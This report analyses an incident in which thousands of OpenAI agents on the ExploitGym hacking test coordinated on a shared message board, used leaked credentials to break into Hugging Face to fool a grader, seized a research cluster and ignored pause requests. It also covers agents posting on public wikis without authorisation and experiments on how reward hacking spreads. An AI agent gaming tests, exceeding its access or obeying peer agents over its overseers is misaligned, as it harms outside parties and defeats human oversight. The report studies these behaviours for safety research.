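The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. The test's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of the target programs.

The messaging began before the July test. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking whether others had found a missing file. It left the note in a shared service that OpenAI's agents used to install software. More agents learned to leave messages there, and by 4 July their activity had overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and then resumed testing. One of its teams had noticed the messaging in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the messaging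 was.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in the rebuilt service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed a grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the grader. On 9 July, an agent with a large remaining budget began assigning work to others. On 10 July, another agent posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found online. Many agents hoped Hugging Face's servers held information about how the grader worked, and on 11 July they broke in.

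Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent took part. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, the day agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters.

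The grader the agents feared did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flag they had worked out days earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

### What the common score explains

The score explains most of what the agents were looking for. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

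| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. When the system assigned each agent one main reason, that reason was the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Even if many labels are wrong, most of these agents were apparently trying to pass the test.

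Agents mainly turned to one another after getting stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents evidently needed both a common score and a task they couldn't complete honestly before they turned to one another.

Most agents judged by the same score never joined in. The 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 percent of those OpenAI launched. Some of the others may have solved their tasks, and some probably ran out of budget before joining, since OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

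The score also doesn't explain why agents made sacrifices for one another. OpenAI scored each agent separately, so none gained from another's success. Yet some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might help the rest. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run to help them. It agreed, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to nothing. By that reasoning it had little to lose, but helping the others would still not raise its score.

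A reliable way to fool the grader would have been what economists call a public good, because every agent could have used it without leaving less for the others. People often contribute too little to public goods because they can benefit from others' work without doing any themselves. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding among the agents.

The agents' common origin may explain some of this cooperation. About 95 percent of them ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype never meant for release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents founded two message boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Two agents also thought of personal mailboxes, apparently independently. Agents often understood messages that seemed to give far too little context, perhaps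 because similar models were working on similar tasks. There was no comparison group of agents running on different models, so nobody can tell how much this similarity mattered.

### What the message board added

Without a way to communicate, the agents might all still have looked for ways to cheat, but they could not have used one another's discoveries. Once one agent had posted the Hugging Face credentials on the board, every agent there could use them. The board also let agents divide the work. The agent that began assigning tasks on 9 July sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

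Some discoveries were impossible for an agent working alone, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and can't use anything it learns from being graded. With the board, it could give up its own attempt and leave the information for others. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved several things that even a very long-running agent would probably not have managed. But the group never found a general way past the imagined grader during the period studied, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. Agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

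Messages between agents affected what they treated as permitted. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it now had permission. Wijk and colleagues read transcripts in which an agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

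The group also sometimes restrained its members. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked about it on the board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea. Some agents that found the board refused to take part in the attack. But a search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

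The 90 percent participation rate probably overstates how persuasive the messages were. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and such agents may have been easy to recruit. To measure the board's influence, researchers would have to show it to agents chosen at random.

### Did training teach the agents to defer?

Developers train some agents as subagents, which carry out parts of a job for another agent called an orchestrator. A subagent succeeds by accepting the orchestrator's instructions. If it learns this too generally, it may obey any agent that sounds in charge.

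According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that this training played an important role in making its agents defer to others. OpenAI's own August account makes a narrower claim. It attributes the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training, which OpenAI believes carried over to tasks where agents were meant to work alone. OpenAI also acknowledges that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

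This would explain the agents' sacrifices better than the score does, but nobody has published a test of it. One researcher suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, whose agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training two copies of a model, only one of them on subagent tasks, and then giving both the same impossible task and message board.

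Rewards during training may also have made the research model more likely to cheat in the July test. OpenAI found that complex cheating and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and it says that training reinforced the cheating. Training makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely to recur, which is a form of selection pressure.

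The problem also appears outside OpenAI and outside hacking. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training but has not confirmed it.

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents, whose task involved looking up information on the web, were supposed to have read-only access, but they used the wiki to ask one another for answers. They kept this up for weeks (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

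OpenAI also went weeks without disclosing the wiki activity, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described other sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, including posting messages.

### Experiments on how cheating spreads

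Experiments can separate the effects of a scoring rule from those of seeing what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

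Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams that kept a shared record of their members' work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 (44 percent) cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record (6 percent) cheated.

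Seeing another agent succeed by cheating raised the rate much further. In another experiment, Vaid placed up to three accepted cheats in the record and measured how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting cheats did not stop all copying. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that saw them still cheated. In a separate experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

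Vaid argues that an accepted cheat acts as permission, much as people break a rule more readily when they see others get away with it. The effect of the audit note supports this. But agents may also copy a cheat because it gives them a method that works. When the cheat was labeled as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the same code was labeled as a teammate's. Most of the copying therefore did not depend on a teammate's example.

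The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no confirmation that their cheating would be accepted, so Vaid's experiments without labels are a closer comparison. In one of these, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but only 18 did when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. In another experiment, warnings worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted. 82 percent of the warned agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

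Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of this cheating may have been a response to failure rather than imitation. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

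An agent's memory seems to affect how long the habit lasts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Similarly, Cahyono found that agents stopped approving unverified work once they no longer remembered doing so. In the large networks, where no cheat was labeled as accepted, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

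These results may not apply to every model. About 80 percent of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues made one agent cheat and studied whether others copied it. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. They point out that a model may copy less because it can't get the cheat to work.

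Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than the same model did on its own. Such comparisons need careful checking, because in Vaid's first result, teams seemed far more dishonest than lone agents until Vaid gave both the same sentence about how to succeed.

### Cooperation that the developer asked for

Sharing discoveries and dividing up work are useful when people have asked for them. In Anthropic's authorised search for software flaws, described in the previous section, agents that shared a forum found about three times as many flaws as agents that worked separately with the same amount of computing. They had no such advantage in the code that both groups searched.

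Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack. Many agents acting at once can do more before anyone responds, and one agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for. If he is right, Anthropic's experiment underestimates both what a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do and how much coordination could help defenders who have to respond quickly.

### How far the incident generalises

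Anderson concludes from this and other incidents that safety does not automatically carry over from single agents to groups. Even if each agent refuses a harmful task or is easy to monitor, a group of them may lack these properties. He is particularly concerned about many agents turning harmful at once. The agents in July were dangerous because similar agents reacted in similar ways to the same situation, without the secret, lasting goal that safety researchers have often worried about. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

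Anderson also expects uncontrolled groups of agents to have more ambitious goals than single agents, since an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help. He accepts that the evidence from July is mixed. The agents attacked another company, but for the modest goal of passing a test.

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who studies responsible AI, holds the developers responsible. OpenAI's account gives considerable support to this view. The company gave agents tasks that some of them could not complete, connected them to the same service and did not act on early signs that they were using it to communicate. It also ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. Dignum's view is compatible with Anderson's explanation, because a developer can be responsible for an environment in which agents lead one another astray.

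Because safeguards were missing, the incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would break into the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both figures come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves and did not investigate whether the safeguards worked.

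Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs very large numbers of agents. Suppose that one agent in 50 would start an unauthorised message board without safeguards, and one in 5,000 with them. If 10,000 agents with safeguards acted independently, the chance that at least one started a board would still be 86 percent. The safeguards should also make other agents less likely to join, so the board might stay small. But a test of one agent, or even a hundred, would probably miss the problem.

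OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The details of the reward will matter. Vaid's agents could stop and report the faulty test, but the system accepted only code that passed that test, so an honest report counted as a failure.
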